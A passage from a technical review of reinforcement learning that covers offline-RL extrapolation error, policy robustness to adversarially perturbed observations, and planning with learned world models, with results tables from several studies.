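Let g_t and g_n be the rates at which extrapolation error grows in the tangent and normal directions. Along a direction u at angle θ to the tangent, the error grows at a rate of at most g_t cos θ + g_n sin θ. If g_t is 0.5 and g_n is 5, tilting u 10° away from the tangent raises this limit from 0.5 to 1.36.

The name comes from a block on a slope, which friction holds in place until the slope becomes too steep. Kim and Lee derive a similar threshold for the angle:

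tan θ ≤ λ / κ

Here κ is g_n / g_t, and λ is the ratio of the largest possible g_n to the largest possible g_t. The theory starts from the plausible but unproven assumption that error grows most slowly along the tangent. The threshold is less useful than it looks because, if both rates reach their largest values, λ equals κ and the permitted angle is 45°, however dangerous the normal direction is. The algorithm never calculates λ, κ or θ, so the theory motivates its design but does not determine its behavior.

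The algorithm shifts and scales the action range so that every component runs from −1 to 1. For each recorded action a, it then constructs unit vectors perpendicular to a and to one another, which gives five vectors for the walker's six torques. It treats these vectors as unsupported actions, and at each update it selects the one with the lowest Q-value as a "background" example.

A contrastive variational autoencoder learns from the recorded and background actions together. This generative model has two encoders, one for features specific to the recorded actions and one for features that both groups share. An extra loss term keeps the two sets of features independent. The decoder reconstructs recorded actions from both sets and background actions from the shared set alone. To generate candidate actions, the model sets the shared features to zero, and the critic picks the one with the highest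 value.

A vector perpendicular to the action is not, in general, normal to the manifold. Suppose a robot has two torques and the actions recorded at some state lie on a circle of radius 1 about the origin. At the action (1, 0), the perpendicular vector (0, 1) is tangent to the circle, and the normal direction is that of the action itself. The algorithm therefore swaps the tangent and normal directions. The vector (0, 1) is also a point on the circle, so the autoencoder may be trained to treat the same action as both recorded and unsupported.

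Kim and Lee prove only that an encoder that preserves angles maps perpendicular vectors to perpendicular codes. To conclude that these codes are normal to the manifold, they assume that an action's own code points along the manifold. That assumption holds if the recorded actions at a state differ only in strength, as when a robot makes the same push harder or more gently, but it fails for the circle.

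The mistake matters less in higher dimensions. If the manifold has 3 dimensions in a space of 17 torques, 16 vectors are perpendicular to the action. On average, they are 12.5% tangent to the manifold (by squared length) if the action is tangent, as assumed, and 19% if it is normal. They are mostly normal in both cases. For the circle, the figures are 0% and 100%.

An argument about tangent and normal directions close to a does not apply to a background action, because the action is the vector v itself, not a small step from a towards v. Its distance from a is √(‖a‖² + 1), which is at least half the range of a torque. The algorithm also selects the perpendicular vector with the lowest critic value, whereas extrapolation error does most harm at actions whose value the critic overestimates.

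The returns are nevertheless competitive. These are the best average returns over five seeds and five million steps, with standard deviations, for agents that collected their own data:

| Algorithm | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frictional Q-Learning | 3,517 ± 50 | 16,000 ± 328 | 5,720 ± 408 | 6,471 ± 323 | 6,727 ± 625 |
| TD3 | 3,718 ± 56 | 15,343 ± 628 | 5,247 ± 709 | 6,832 ± 213 | 6,356 ± 488 |
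| Soft actor-critic | 3,312 ± 296 | 15,477 ± 245 | 5,555 ± 452 | 6,139 ± 180 | 6,302 ± 412 |
| DDPG | 2,448 ± 413 | 16,173 ± 1,025 | 2,440 ± 677 | 1,482 ± 1,110 | 3,789 ± 535 |

Frictional Q-Learning scored highest on Walker2D and Humanoid, but with five seeds its leads are no more than about one standard error of the difference. It trailed TD3 more clearly, by about two standard errors on Ant and six on Hopper.

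Kim and Lee also trained it offline on a million steps from DDPG agents acting without noise. It outperformed most of those agents, while BCQ stayed at about their level. Since a deterministic policy takes one action per state, these data have hardly any tangent directions in action space. The improvement over BCQ may come just from training the generative model with negative examples. Replacing the perpendicular background actions with random ones would test this, but the experiments do not include that comparison.

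### Diffusion and flow policies

A policy that outputs a single average action cannot represent a choice between steering left and steering right. Diffusion and flow policies can, because they generate each action from random noise, and different noise can lead to different actions. Such a policy approximates the recorded actions well when it is trained only to imitate them. The remaining question is how to use a critic to improve on those actions.

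One option is to follow the critic's gradient, either during training or while generating an action. Suppose again that the recorded actions lie on the unit circle, and that the critic's gradient at (1, 0) is (2, 0.5). A step of 0.1 times the gradient takes the action to (1.2, 0.05). This step moves it 0.05 along the circle and 0.2 away from it, in the direction where the data least constrain the critic's slope. The policy's later generation steps may pull the action back towards the circle, but strong guidance can outweigh them. If training uses the gradient instead, the policy learns to generate actions off the circle.

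Reranking uses the critic's values but not its gradient. The imitating policy generates N candidate actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest value under the critic. The candidates stay about as close to the data as the policy's ordinary samples, and the critic's slopes perpendicular to the data cannot move them. BCQ with Φ = 0 already worked this way, although it also used the candidates to train its critic.

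Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far training with a critic moves a policy. They started three policies from the same weights and marked out the region containing about 95% of an imitating policy's actions. After training, the imitating policy placed 6.8% of its actions outside this region. The policy trained to maximise Q with an imitation penalty placed 16.8% outside, and the one trained by weighted regression 31.3%. The last figure is surprising because weighted regression never follows the critic's gradient and only reweights recorded actions. Reweighting can evidently distort a policy too, perhaps because a few heavily weighted examples dominate training.

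They then tested reranking on 30 tasks in which simulated robots must reach a given goal. With an IQL critic, the average success rate rose from 47.9% for a policy trained with the critic to 68.5% for a frozen imitating policy with reranking. The table shows success rates on a puzzle that a robot arm solves by pressing buttons:

| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
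| Imitating policy | 0.0 | 32.0 | 64.4 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| Policy trained with the critic | 32.0 | 63.6 | 71.6 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 66.2 |

Most of the gain on this puzzle comes from reranking, although Lin and colleagues emphasise the benefit of keeping the critic out of the policy's training. Reranking alone raised the second policy from 32.0% to 71.6%. The imitating policy's best result is 6.6 points higher, but results varied by 8 to 11 points between runs.

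More candidates do not always help. In a task with two cubes, success peaked at 77% with four candidates and fell to 62% with 32. If 6.8% of candidates lie outside the familiar region, a set of four includes at least one of them about 25% of the time, and a set of 32 does so about 90% of the time. Taking the maximum over a larger set also makes it more likely that the selected candidate's value is overestimated. The extra candidates add little computing time, since generating and ranking 32 in parallel took less than a millisecond.

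### The cost of staying close to poor data

Reranking can choose only among the actions the policy generates. If the best action makes up 1% of the policy's samples, a set of 32 candidates will include it about 27% of the time. If the action is missing from the data, the policy may never generate it. Lin and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method.

Algorithms that limit how far the policy can move from the data have a similar problem. Choi and colleagues varied the strength of the imitation term in TD3+BC on nine locomotion datasets, and the average score was 66.6 with a strong term, 41.9 with a moderate one and 19.3 with a weak one. Loosening the limit therefore exposes the policy to the critic's errors before the policy can gain much from better actions.

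Their remedy is a chain of policies. The first stays close to the data, and only it supplies actions for the critic's targets. Each later policy stays close to its predecessor, and the agent acts with only the last. With the same total allowance for change, a chain of four averaged 69.1, 79.9 and 41.4 in the three ranges. In a separate comparison, the first policy stayed closer to the recorded actions than TD3+BC's did, while the last moved further away.

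In a control experiment, Choi and colleagues anchored all the later policies to the first one, and the average score hardly changed. The benefit may therefore come mainly from using cautious actions in the targets and bolder ones in the environment, rather than from anchoring each policy to the previous one.

The strength of CQL's penalty, α, also needs tuning. On the two-cube task, Lin and colleagues found that the policy's actions were closest to the data at α = 2, but success peaked at α = 10. Above that, success fell and the actions came no closer to the data. They suspect that a strong penalty shrinks the differences between all the critic's values, so that it can no longer rank even familiar actions well.

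Choi and Xu object that CQL and Cal-QL favour every recorded action over the policy's alternatives, even if the recorded action came from a failed attempt. For successful attempts, their algorithm, RankQ, trains the critic to rank the recorded action highest, followed by a slightly altered version, a more heavily altered one, and a random action. For failed attempts, it requires only that the recorded action rank above a random one. The ranking assumes that actions closer to a successful one are better, which will sometimes be false.

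The RankQ experiments used agents that continue learning after offline training. With only 200 recorded attempts per task, RankQ improved a pretrained robot policy's average success rate in simulation by 38.2 points more than the next best method. In a separate test with more data, success at stacking real cubes rose from 43.1% to 88.9%. These results may not carry over to agents that stay offline, because they have no later experience to correct a wrong ranking.

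### Is the critic really the bottleneck?

All these remedies assume that offline agents underperform because their value estimates are wrong at unseen actions. Geng, Li and colleagues call that explanation incomplete in *Effective Offline RL Needs Going Beyond Pessimism*. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested it directly in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* and concluded that the policy is often the larger problem, both in how it learns from the critic and in how it behaves in new states.

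They first trained critics and policies separately, varying the amount of data for each, in more than 15,000 runs across eight environments. The method for turning a critic into a policy often mattered more than the method for training the critic. DDPG+BC, which follows the critic's gradient with an imitation penalty, did as well as or better than AWR in 15 of 16 settings. AWR's actions stay within the convex hull of the recorded actions, while DDPG+BC's can fall somewhat outside it.

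DDPG+BC also beat reranking in most settings, which conflicts with Lin and colleagues' advice to keep the critic's gradient away from the policy. The datasets may explain part of the disagreement. Some of DDPG+BC's largest leads came on data from exploratory policies, where good actions may be rare or absent and a policy gains by choosing actions outside the data. Lin and colleagues also used more expressive flow policies and different tasks, so neither result shows which approach is better in general.

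Park and colleagues measured how far an IQL policy's actions were from an expert's in three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the states the policy itself reached. They then trained the agent further on new experience in six environments. In many of these, the error fell in the states the policy reached but stayed flat in the other two sets. The error in the states the policy reached was also the best predictor of performance.

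A flat error shows only that new experience did not improve the policy on its data, where it may still have been suboptimal. More importantly, the critics in these experiments came from methods such as IQL that avoid unseen actions. The results therefore show what limits an agent once extrapolation error is under control, and they don't suggest that this error can be safely ignored.

A further experiment helps to separate the policy's errors from the critic's. While the agent was running, Park and colleagues shifted each action slightly along the gradient of the frozen critic:

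a ← a + β∇Q(s, a)

This improved performance on many tasks, so the critic must have contained useful information about new states that the policy had not learned. The improvement also shows that a small step along the critic's gradient can be worth the risk of leaving the manifold.

Lin and colleagues agree that turning a critic into a policy is a bottleneck, but their results show that the choice of critic still greatly affects success. On the two-cube task, they paired the same kind of frozen imitation policy with three critics. Success averaged 79% with IQL, 61% with ordinary Q-learning and 26% with a critic designed for long tasks.

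None of the action limits specify what a policy should do in states missing from the dataset. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2024) therefore constrain states and actions together in *ODICE*. Their value function's update combines a gradient from the current state with one from the next state, and the two can cancel each other. They remove the part of the next-state gradient that is parallel to the current-state gradient, and show that the remainder discourages the policy from drifting into unfamiliar states. On D4RL, the method outperformed strong algorithms that constrain only actions.

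If more data can be collected, Park and colleagues recommend covering more states, particularly around those a good policy would visit, even if the actions are worse. In their tests, adding noise to an expert's actions generally produced more useful datasets than recording the expert alone.

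## Making a policy less sensitive to its observations

An algorithm can restrict the actions its policy chooses, but not the observations that a worn sensor or an attacker supplies. Methods for reducing sensitivity to observations change the training data, limit how strongly the policy responds to small changes in its observations, or correct the observations before they reach the policy.

### Noise and randomised simulation

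The cheapest remedy is to add random noise ξ to each training observation while keeping the target y the same. If the entries of ξ are independent with a small standard deviation σ, a network f that nearly fits its data has an average squared error of about

(f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖²

The second term penalises slopes in every direction, including those normal to the data. On the joint-angle circle, f and g give the same outputs for perfect readings, although their normal slopes at (1, 0) are 1 and 101. If the reading at (1, 0) has radial noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the average squared error is 0.0004 for f and about 4.1 for g, so training favours f.

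Adding noise to the observations also changes the weights that clean data never change. The robot's 80 silent contact sensors then read ξ instead of zero. In a linear model trained on half the squared error, each step multiplies their weights by 1 − ησ² on average. Weight decay with λ = σ² has the same effect, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 matches the earlier example's λ of 0.005.

However, noise along the data manifold also flattens slopes the policy needs. If a reading has standard deviation s and the right slope is 1, a linear model trained with noise of standard deviation σ learns a slope of s²/(s² + σ²). With σ = 0.1, the learned slope is 0.99 for s = 1 but only 0.5 for s = 0.1. Removing the tangent part of the noise with the projection P would prevent this flattening, as long as the estimate of P is good.

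Domain randomisation trains a policy on new situations, whereas adding noise mostly creates observations that match no state. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws new values for properties such as masses, lighting, textures and sensor noise. For example, moving the camera between episodes gives a robot policy data along a direction in observation space that a fixed camera leaves out. This protects the policy if real conditions fall within the randomised range, but a very wide range can make it too cautious in all of them.

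Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, widen the range of simulation parameters step by step. They train several critics to fit familiar data well and data from the newest, slightly wider range badly. They then test the critics on a small dataset from the environment where the policy will run. If the critics disagree by more than a threshold, the researchers widen the range and train again. Agreement suggests that the real data look familiar, but not that the policy will perform well. Because the loss pushes each critic away from its own target rather than from the other critics, the critics could all err in the same way and still agree.

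### Penalising changes of action

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* penalises the policy's sensitivity directly. It models the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, an adversary sees the true state s and shows the agent an altered state ŝ from a permitted set B(s). This set usually contains every observation whose scaled readings each differ from those of s by at most ε. The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the environment applies that action to s.

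For a fixed policy, the worst adversary and the resulting return are well defined, but there may be no policy that is best in every state. A policy that acts partly at random can also beat every deterministic one. In an example with three states, the adversary makes the policy that is optimal without an adversary choose the wrong action in every state and get no reward, while a policy that ignores its observation and acts at random still gets some.

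The researchers therefore bound the damage. The loss of return is at most α times the largest total variation distance between the action distributions at s and ŝ. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the constant to

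α = 2R / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest reward in magnitude, and replaced the largest distance with an average over the states the policy visits. For γ = 0.99, α is 20,000R instead of the original 19,802R. Two returns can never differ by more than 200R, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below 0.01. It is a reason to keep changes of action small, but seldom a useful guarantee.

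If the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance C, the penalty at each visited state is

½ max (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

where the maximum is over all ŝ in B(s). For a Q-network, the penalty instead keeps the preferred action's value above the others throughout B(s). To find the maximum, the algorithm either takes noisy gradient steps or uses convex relaxation, which carries upper and lower bounds through the layers to limit the output over the whole set.

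The table shows average returns without an attack and under the strongest of five attacks. The middle column shows results for a simpler defence, which trains PPO with attacked observations in half of the steps.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Trained on attacked observations | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Walker2D | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
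| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

The ordinary Humanoid policy scored 5,648 under random noise of the same size, so a test with random noise would not have revealed its weakness.

The penalty did not reduce ordinary return on these three tasks, but it can do so substantially. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that on HalfCheetah the penalty raised the worst return from −660 to 3,028 but lowered the ordinary return from 7,117 to 3,632. The penalty reduces useful sensitivity to observations along with harmful sensitivity. If two states need different actions but are close enough for their permitted sets to overlap, no policy that sees only the current observation can be right in both.

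The policy's current action may also be wrong, in which case the penalty preserves a mistake. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) criticizes RADIAL for this. RADIAL is a related method that trains on the worst loss a permitted perturbation could cause. When trained with a larger ε, RADIAL's Q-networks earned less return on unperturbed observations, while the paper's own method, CAR-DQN, largely maintained its return.

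Andam and colleagues added the 2020 penalty to RADIAL and to WocaR-RL, which trains an extra critic to estimate worst-case returns. This improved the worst return of both methods on all three tasks tested. They also adjusted the penalty's weight during training, raising it while the estimated loss under attack exceeded a tolerance, such as 20% of the return, and lowering it otherwise.

On HalfCheetah, their best variants scored 4,983 without an attack and 4,802 under the worst of 2,328 learned attackers. The corresponding scores were 5,585 and 4,644 on Walker2D, and 2,617 and 1,487 on Hopper, a drop of over 40%. A stricter tolerance does not always help. Under one type of attack on HalfCheetah, the RADIAL-based variant scored 4,680 with a tolerance of 20% but only 888 with 10%.

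### Training against a learned attacker

A policy can be fragile even when its value function is exact. Zhang and colleagues show this on a small grid with a goal and several traps. The agent stores its values in a table, so there is no network error, yet an attacker that shifts its observed position by one cell can repeatedly send it into a trap. An agent that remembers its earlier observations and actions can avoid nearly all the harm.

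An attacker can be trained against a fixed policy with ordinary reinforcement learning. The attacker's action is the altered observation, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. It doesn't need access to the policy's weights or gradients. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) updates the attacker and the policy in turn.

ATLA worked best for policies with memory and the 2020 penalty. On HalfCheetah, such a policy scored 6,157 without an attack and 4,806 under the strongest attack. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the scores were 5,359 and 3,765. Without memory or the penalty, ATLA's policy for Ant fell from 4,894 to 33 under attack. ATLA also needs more experience than ordinary PPO. On HalfCheetah, it trained for 5 million steps instead of 2 million.

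The attacker's strength is hard to set. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a training attack that is too strong can make the task unsolvable, so the agent has nothing to learn from, while a weak one produces little robustness. An overly strong attack may explain why the policies trained on attacked observations in the table above collapsed.

Another option is to choose each action on the assumption that an attacker may have altered the observation. Suppose an observation could have come from either of two states. Action A is worth 10 in the first and −5 in the second, while action B is worth 6 and 5. An agent that assumes it is in the first state picks A, but B has the better worst case. Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning picks the action with the best worst case over all states that fit the agent's history, and uses the same worst-case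 reasoning in its training targets.

Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, separated the two uses by testing each trained Q-function with both the worst-case rule and the ordinary one. On two grid worlds and a pole-balancing task, most of the protection came from using the worst-case rule at test time. An agent trained on attacked observations, but with ordinary targets and the ordinary rule, was about as vulnerable as an undefended one. The worst-case rule requires a search at every decision and can be too cautious when nobody is attacking. On the two continuous tasks, the researchers tracked the possible states using the exact dynamics, which a real robot would have to estimate.

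### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

Bounding the policy's Lipschitz constant by L guarantees that any two inputs a distance d apart produce actions at most Ld apart. This holds for all inputs, whereas noise and penalties act only near the training observations. A simple way to enforce the bound is to rescale every weight matrix so that its norm is at most 1 and multiply the final output by L. ReLU units don't increase distances, so the whole network then satisfies the bound. The rescaling also limits the weights that remain untrained on clean data.

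If each of the walker's 17 scaled readings is wrong by at most 0.05, the observation moves by at most 0.05 × √17, or about 0.21. With L = 2, the action can change by at most 0.41. Measuring distance by the largest error in any one reading may be more natural. A 2024 design by Nie, Ji and colleagues does this, and *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) cites it among robust architectures. If each of a Q-network's values can change by at most Ld, the preferred action stays the same when its value exceeds the next highest by more than 2Ld.

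The bound limits tangent and normal slopes equally. If a joint has to switch from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other within a distance of 0.1, L must be at least 20, and the bound then allows equally steep responses to impossible readings. The product of the layers' norms is also usually higher than the network's true constant, so keeping the product low restricts the policy more than necessary. Even with a low bound, a small change in action can make a robot fall.

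### Projecting the observation back to the data

Another option is to leave the policy alone and replace each observation with the nearest real one. On the joint-angle circle, this is done by dividing the reading by its length, so (1.02, 0) becomes (1, 0), where f and g agree. An autoencoder's reconstruction approximates this projection. A diffusion model can do the same by treating the displacement as noise to remove, and it can use recent observations to choose between possible states.

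Projection removes displacements normal to the manifold but keeps tangent ones. If a fault turns the reading for 0° into the reading for 20°, projection leaves it unchanged because it is still on the circle. Projection can even magnify an error. If a failed sensor returns two numbers close to zero, a change of less than 0.03 can reverse the joint's apparent direction, since (0.01, −0.01) projects to −45° and (−0.01, 0.01) to 135°. The policy then receives a valid-looking observation of the wrong state, so any run-time alarm should check the raw observation as well.

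*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu et al., 2025) presents SHIFT, an attack that exploits this weakness in agents with camera input. A diffusion model generates a plausible next image from recent history, and the agent's critic steers it towards images that cause harmful actions. In a driving simulator, one version erased the pedestrians at a crossing from the images. Another produced a consistent false history in which the car had already passed the crossing.

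They tested it on DP-DQN, which combines a diffusion denoiser with a cautious policy, in the Atari game Freeway. An undefended agent scores 34.1 there without an attack. These are DP-DQN's scores:

| Attack | Return |
|---|---|
| Search, up to 1/255 per pixel | 30.0 |
| Search, up to 15/255 per pixel | 29.0 |
| Rotation by one degree | 27.2 |
| Shift by one pixel | 26.8 |
| SHIFT with the true history | 21.8 |
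| SHIFT with a false history | 10.6 |

An autoencoder's reconstruction error was about 1.0 for the SHIFT images and 3.5 for images with search perturbations of at most 1/255. The SHIFT images therefore lay closer to the learned surface, which left a denoiser little to correct. With a second denoiser, DMBP, the policy still scored 22.0 and 19.2 points under the two versions of SHIFT, but in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, it fell to −14.0 and −20.6.

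This is a very hard test because SHIFT can change an image by any amount. If a false history is fully consistent, nothing in it reveals the true state, so the agent needs another source of information, such as a second sensor. Sun and colleagues point out that even one true observation would expose the false history. DP-DQN worked well against ordinary bounded perturbations. Its score of 30.0 under the mildest attack suggests that it loses up to four points of ordinary return, though some of that loss may come from its cautious policy.

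### Do robust policies handle natural changes worse?

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, compared three kinds of agent on altered Atari screens: an ordinary Double DQN agent, one trained with the 2020 penalty and one trained with RADIAL. The changes were simple and required no knowledge of the policy, such as rotating the screen by one to three degrees or shifting it by one or two pixels.

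The table gives the loss of score as a fraction of the gap between the agent's normal score and the game's minimum, averaged over ten runs:

| Change | BankHeist: penalty | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: ordinary | Pong: penalty | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
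| Blurring | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Almost every agent failed completely, because Korkmaz used the same settings that had already defeated ordinary agents. These figures therefore don't show that ordinary agents are more robust. The clearest difference was for blurring in BankHeist, where agents trained with the penalty did much better.

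Her conclusion rests on a second experiment, which varied the strength of the changes. Over a wide range of brightness, contrast, rotation and compression, the two robust agents lost more performance than the ordinary one. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel's brightness made the robust agents collapse but barely affected the ordinary agent. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as the settings suggest, the smallest of these changes is about three times the 1/255 usually allowed in training, so the robust agents had no more of a guarantee at that size than the ordinary one.

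Korkmaz suggests that the training attacks mainly alter fine detail, so agents that learn to resist them become more vulnerable to broad changes, such as a change in brightness. This fits the result for blurring, which removes fine detail. It also fits her earlier *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021), which found that perturbations computed from robust agents contain more broad patterns and less fine detail than those from ordinary agents.

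There seems to be no independent replication of the comparison and no direct reply. Korkmaz cited the finding again in 2024 but did not retest it. The closest independent evidence comes from the SHIFT experiments, and it is mixed. Under the version with the true history, the agent with the 2020 penalty scored 19.4 in Freeway, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary agent. In the driving simulator, it scored 5.4, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary agent and 0.9 for CAR-DQN. SHIFT is not a natural change, and the results don't include the defended agents' scores without an attack, so those agents may have driven worse to begin with. Still, robustness to small pixel changes is not a good predictor of robustness to other changes.

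### Retesting a defended policy

A defence should face new attacks designed with full knowledge of it. One early method trains a policy on observations that an attacker has altered using the critic's gradient. Zhang and colleagues tested such a policy on Hopper, with these average returns:

| Attack | Ordinary policy | Policy trained against the critic attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 2,755 |
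| Critic attack | 1,464 | 2,681 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 2,265 |
| Largest change of action | 1,410 | 1,395 |
| Newly trained attacker | 636 | 291 |

The defended policy keeps 97% of its return against the attack it trained on, while the ordinary policy keeps 46%. When a new attacker is trained against each policy (last row), the defended policy keeps 11% and the ordinary one 20%, so the defence has made the worst case worse. The defended policy learned to resist one way of choosing perturbations, much as KataGo's early training stopped one attack in Go but not its variants.

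For a policy with a denoiser, the new attack has to search through the denoiser and the policy together. If the denoiser uses random numbers, the search should average its gradient over many draws of those numbers.

An attacker's settings need to be tuned to each defence rather than borrowed from another study. Andam and colleagues trained 432 versions of one attacker against each of six defences, and the strongest 5% of settings for one defence overlapped little with those for another. The average return over attackers was also misleading, because the agent with the best average failed catastrophically against some of them. The worst return, or the average over the worst few percent, is a better measure. A full set of 2,328 attackers takes about 1,400 processor-hours per policy and task. Random searches over up to 56 settings came close to the strongest attack of one type, so a search of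 that size may be enough for a first check.

The test should also include changes the policy was not trained on. For camera images, these include altered brightness, rotation and a shifted viewpoint. For a robot like the walker, they include delayed, frozen and wrongly scaled sensor readings.

Finally, the defences need the same training budget. Andam and colleagues trained several for 2 million steps with the same small network. Their own method, Advis, trains no attacker. It calculates how a permitted perturbation could change each recorded action's probability, and reweights the recorded episodes to estimate the return under attack. The returns below are without an attack and under the strongest one:

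| Defence | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D | Training time on HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 2.2 hours |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 | 2.5 hours |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 | 1.7 hours |

Ordinary PPO took 1.2 hours. The time for Advis is from a run with batches about the same size as the others'. With its usual parallel simulators, Advis took 0.9 hours. It had the best worst-case return on every task, but the lowest ordinary return of the three. ATLA was probably at a disadvantage under this budget, since it originally trained for 5 million steps and worked best with memory and the penalty, and it had neither of those here.

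Returns from different studies are hard to compare. On Walker2D, the penalty's worst return was 401 here but 2,908 in the 2021 tests, even though ε and the number of training steps were the same. The studies used different code, simulator versions and ways of selecting agents, and the later one used many more attackers.

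## Planning with learned models without leaving their data

A world model uses each latent state it predicts as the input for its next prediction, so an agent that relies on the model can leave the data manifold even without a faulty sensor or an attacker.

Some agents plan by using the model to search for a sequence of actions with a good predicted outcome. They carry out part or all of it, then usually plan again from the new observation. Others, such as DreamerV3, train a policy and a critic on imagined sequences. Both methods favour actions whose predicted outcomes are too good. If these actions lead to latent states that no observation would produce, the policy and critic receive inputs for which there are no real data, and falsely high values there make the agent favour such states even more.

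### How a search finds the model's errors

DINO-WM, a world model used in several recent studies, encodes camera images with a pretrained vision network and usually predicts one latent state for every five actions. Planners score a plan by the distance between its predicted final latent state and the latent state of the goal image. A common planner, the cross-entropy method (CEM), draws 300 action sequences from a normal distribution, keeps the 30 with the smallest predicted distances, and fits a new distribution to them. After 30 rounds, it returns the mean of the last distribution as the plan.

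Some of the sequences that CEM keeps do lead towards the goal, while others only score well because of errors in the model. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how this balance changes over rounds of search in Wall, a task in which the agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. After 10 rounds, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. After 20 rounds, only 44% did. The plan's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while its predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the search had solved at some point.

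Wall is an extreme case because its data contain a mistake. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the recorded images but only one in the stored positions, so the model underestimates how far an action moves the agent, and the planner chooses actions that are too large. Training on corrected positions raised success to 82%. The problem also occurs in other tasks. When a robot arm had to move a cube, only 3% of the final plan's actions lay outside the range of the training data, but the plan failed on 16% of the problems already solved. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, this failure rate ranged from 0% to 68%.

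Planning can also fail when the model is good enough. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, changed only how CEM samples actions. The standard version draws the five actions in each block independently, so they partly cancel out, whereas neighbouring actions in the training data for one task had a correlation of 0.87. Holding each sampled action for the whole block cut failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so at least 55% of the original failures were avoidable with the same models. Under a different planner, however, holding actions lowered success in a block-pushing task, where 35% of the held five-step movements left the training range.

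### How small errors compound

Suppose each prediction adds an error δ, and the model multiplies any error already in its input by a growth factor g. After H predictions the total error is

δ(gᴴ − 1) / (g − 1)

If each prediction adds an error δ of 0.01, on a scale where real latent states typically differ by about 1, then with a growth factor g of 1.2 the total error is 0.07 after 5 predictions, 0.26 after 10 and 4.7 after 25, by which point the prediction is useless. With g = 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.1. Because g is the model's sensitivity to its own latent input, a steep slope normal to the latent manifold can push each prediction further from it. The calculation is optimistic because it holds δ constant, and δ usually grows away from the data.

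Predicting five actions at a time reduces the number of predictions from 25 to 5. If each prediction adds an error of 0.02 and multiplies the existing error by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, the final error is 1.3 instead of 4.7. But the model has to learn the effects of many more possible inputs, since each one now contains five actions. Replanning after a few actions also helps, because each new observation replaces a prediction that has accumulated error.

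### Agents that drift away from fixed data

Chen and colleagues repeated the tandem experiment with DreamerV3 and also examined how the offline agents fail. On each task, an online agent collected a million steps. One offline agent replayed the online agent's training batches, while another sampled freely from the complete buffer.

In a maze where the agent moves a ball to a goal, only the online agent succeeded. Positions along its final path had a median of 650 visits in the buffer, compared with 54.5 for the agent that sampled freely and 37 for the one that replayed the batches. Both offline agents set off in a poor direction while still in familiar parts of the maze, probably because their policies had exploited errors in the imagined sequences. They then reached positions that the data barely covered. At one of these, the image decoded from the latent state showed the ball near the goal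 when it was still far away. A policy that receives such an inaccurate state is likely to choose another bad action and reach even less familiar positions.

A better world model did not fully solve the problem. Chen and colleagues gave the replaying agent an exact copy of the online agent's model at every training step, but it still did worse than the online agent. The gap was small on a hopping task and large on one with a four-legged robot.

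Changing the data helped more, though training only on the later, mostly successful half of the buffer made performance worse because those data covered fewer states. Data from an agent that sought out states where several models disagreed made offline training much more reliable. But on two difficult tasks, agents trained on purely exploratory data did far worse than those trained on task data, because many of the recorded movements were irrelevant to the task. Rewarding the data-collecting agent for both exploring and performing the task worked better, but the best balance varied between tasks.

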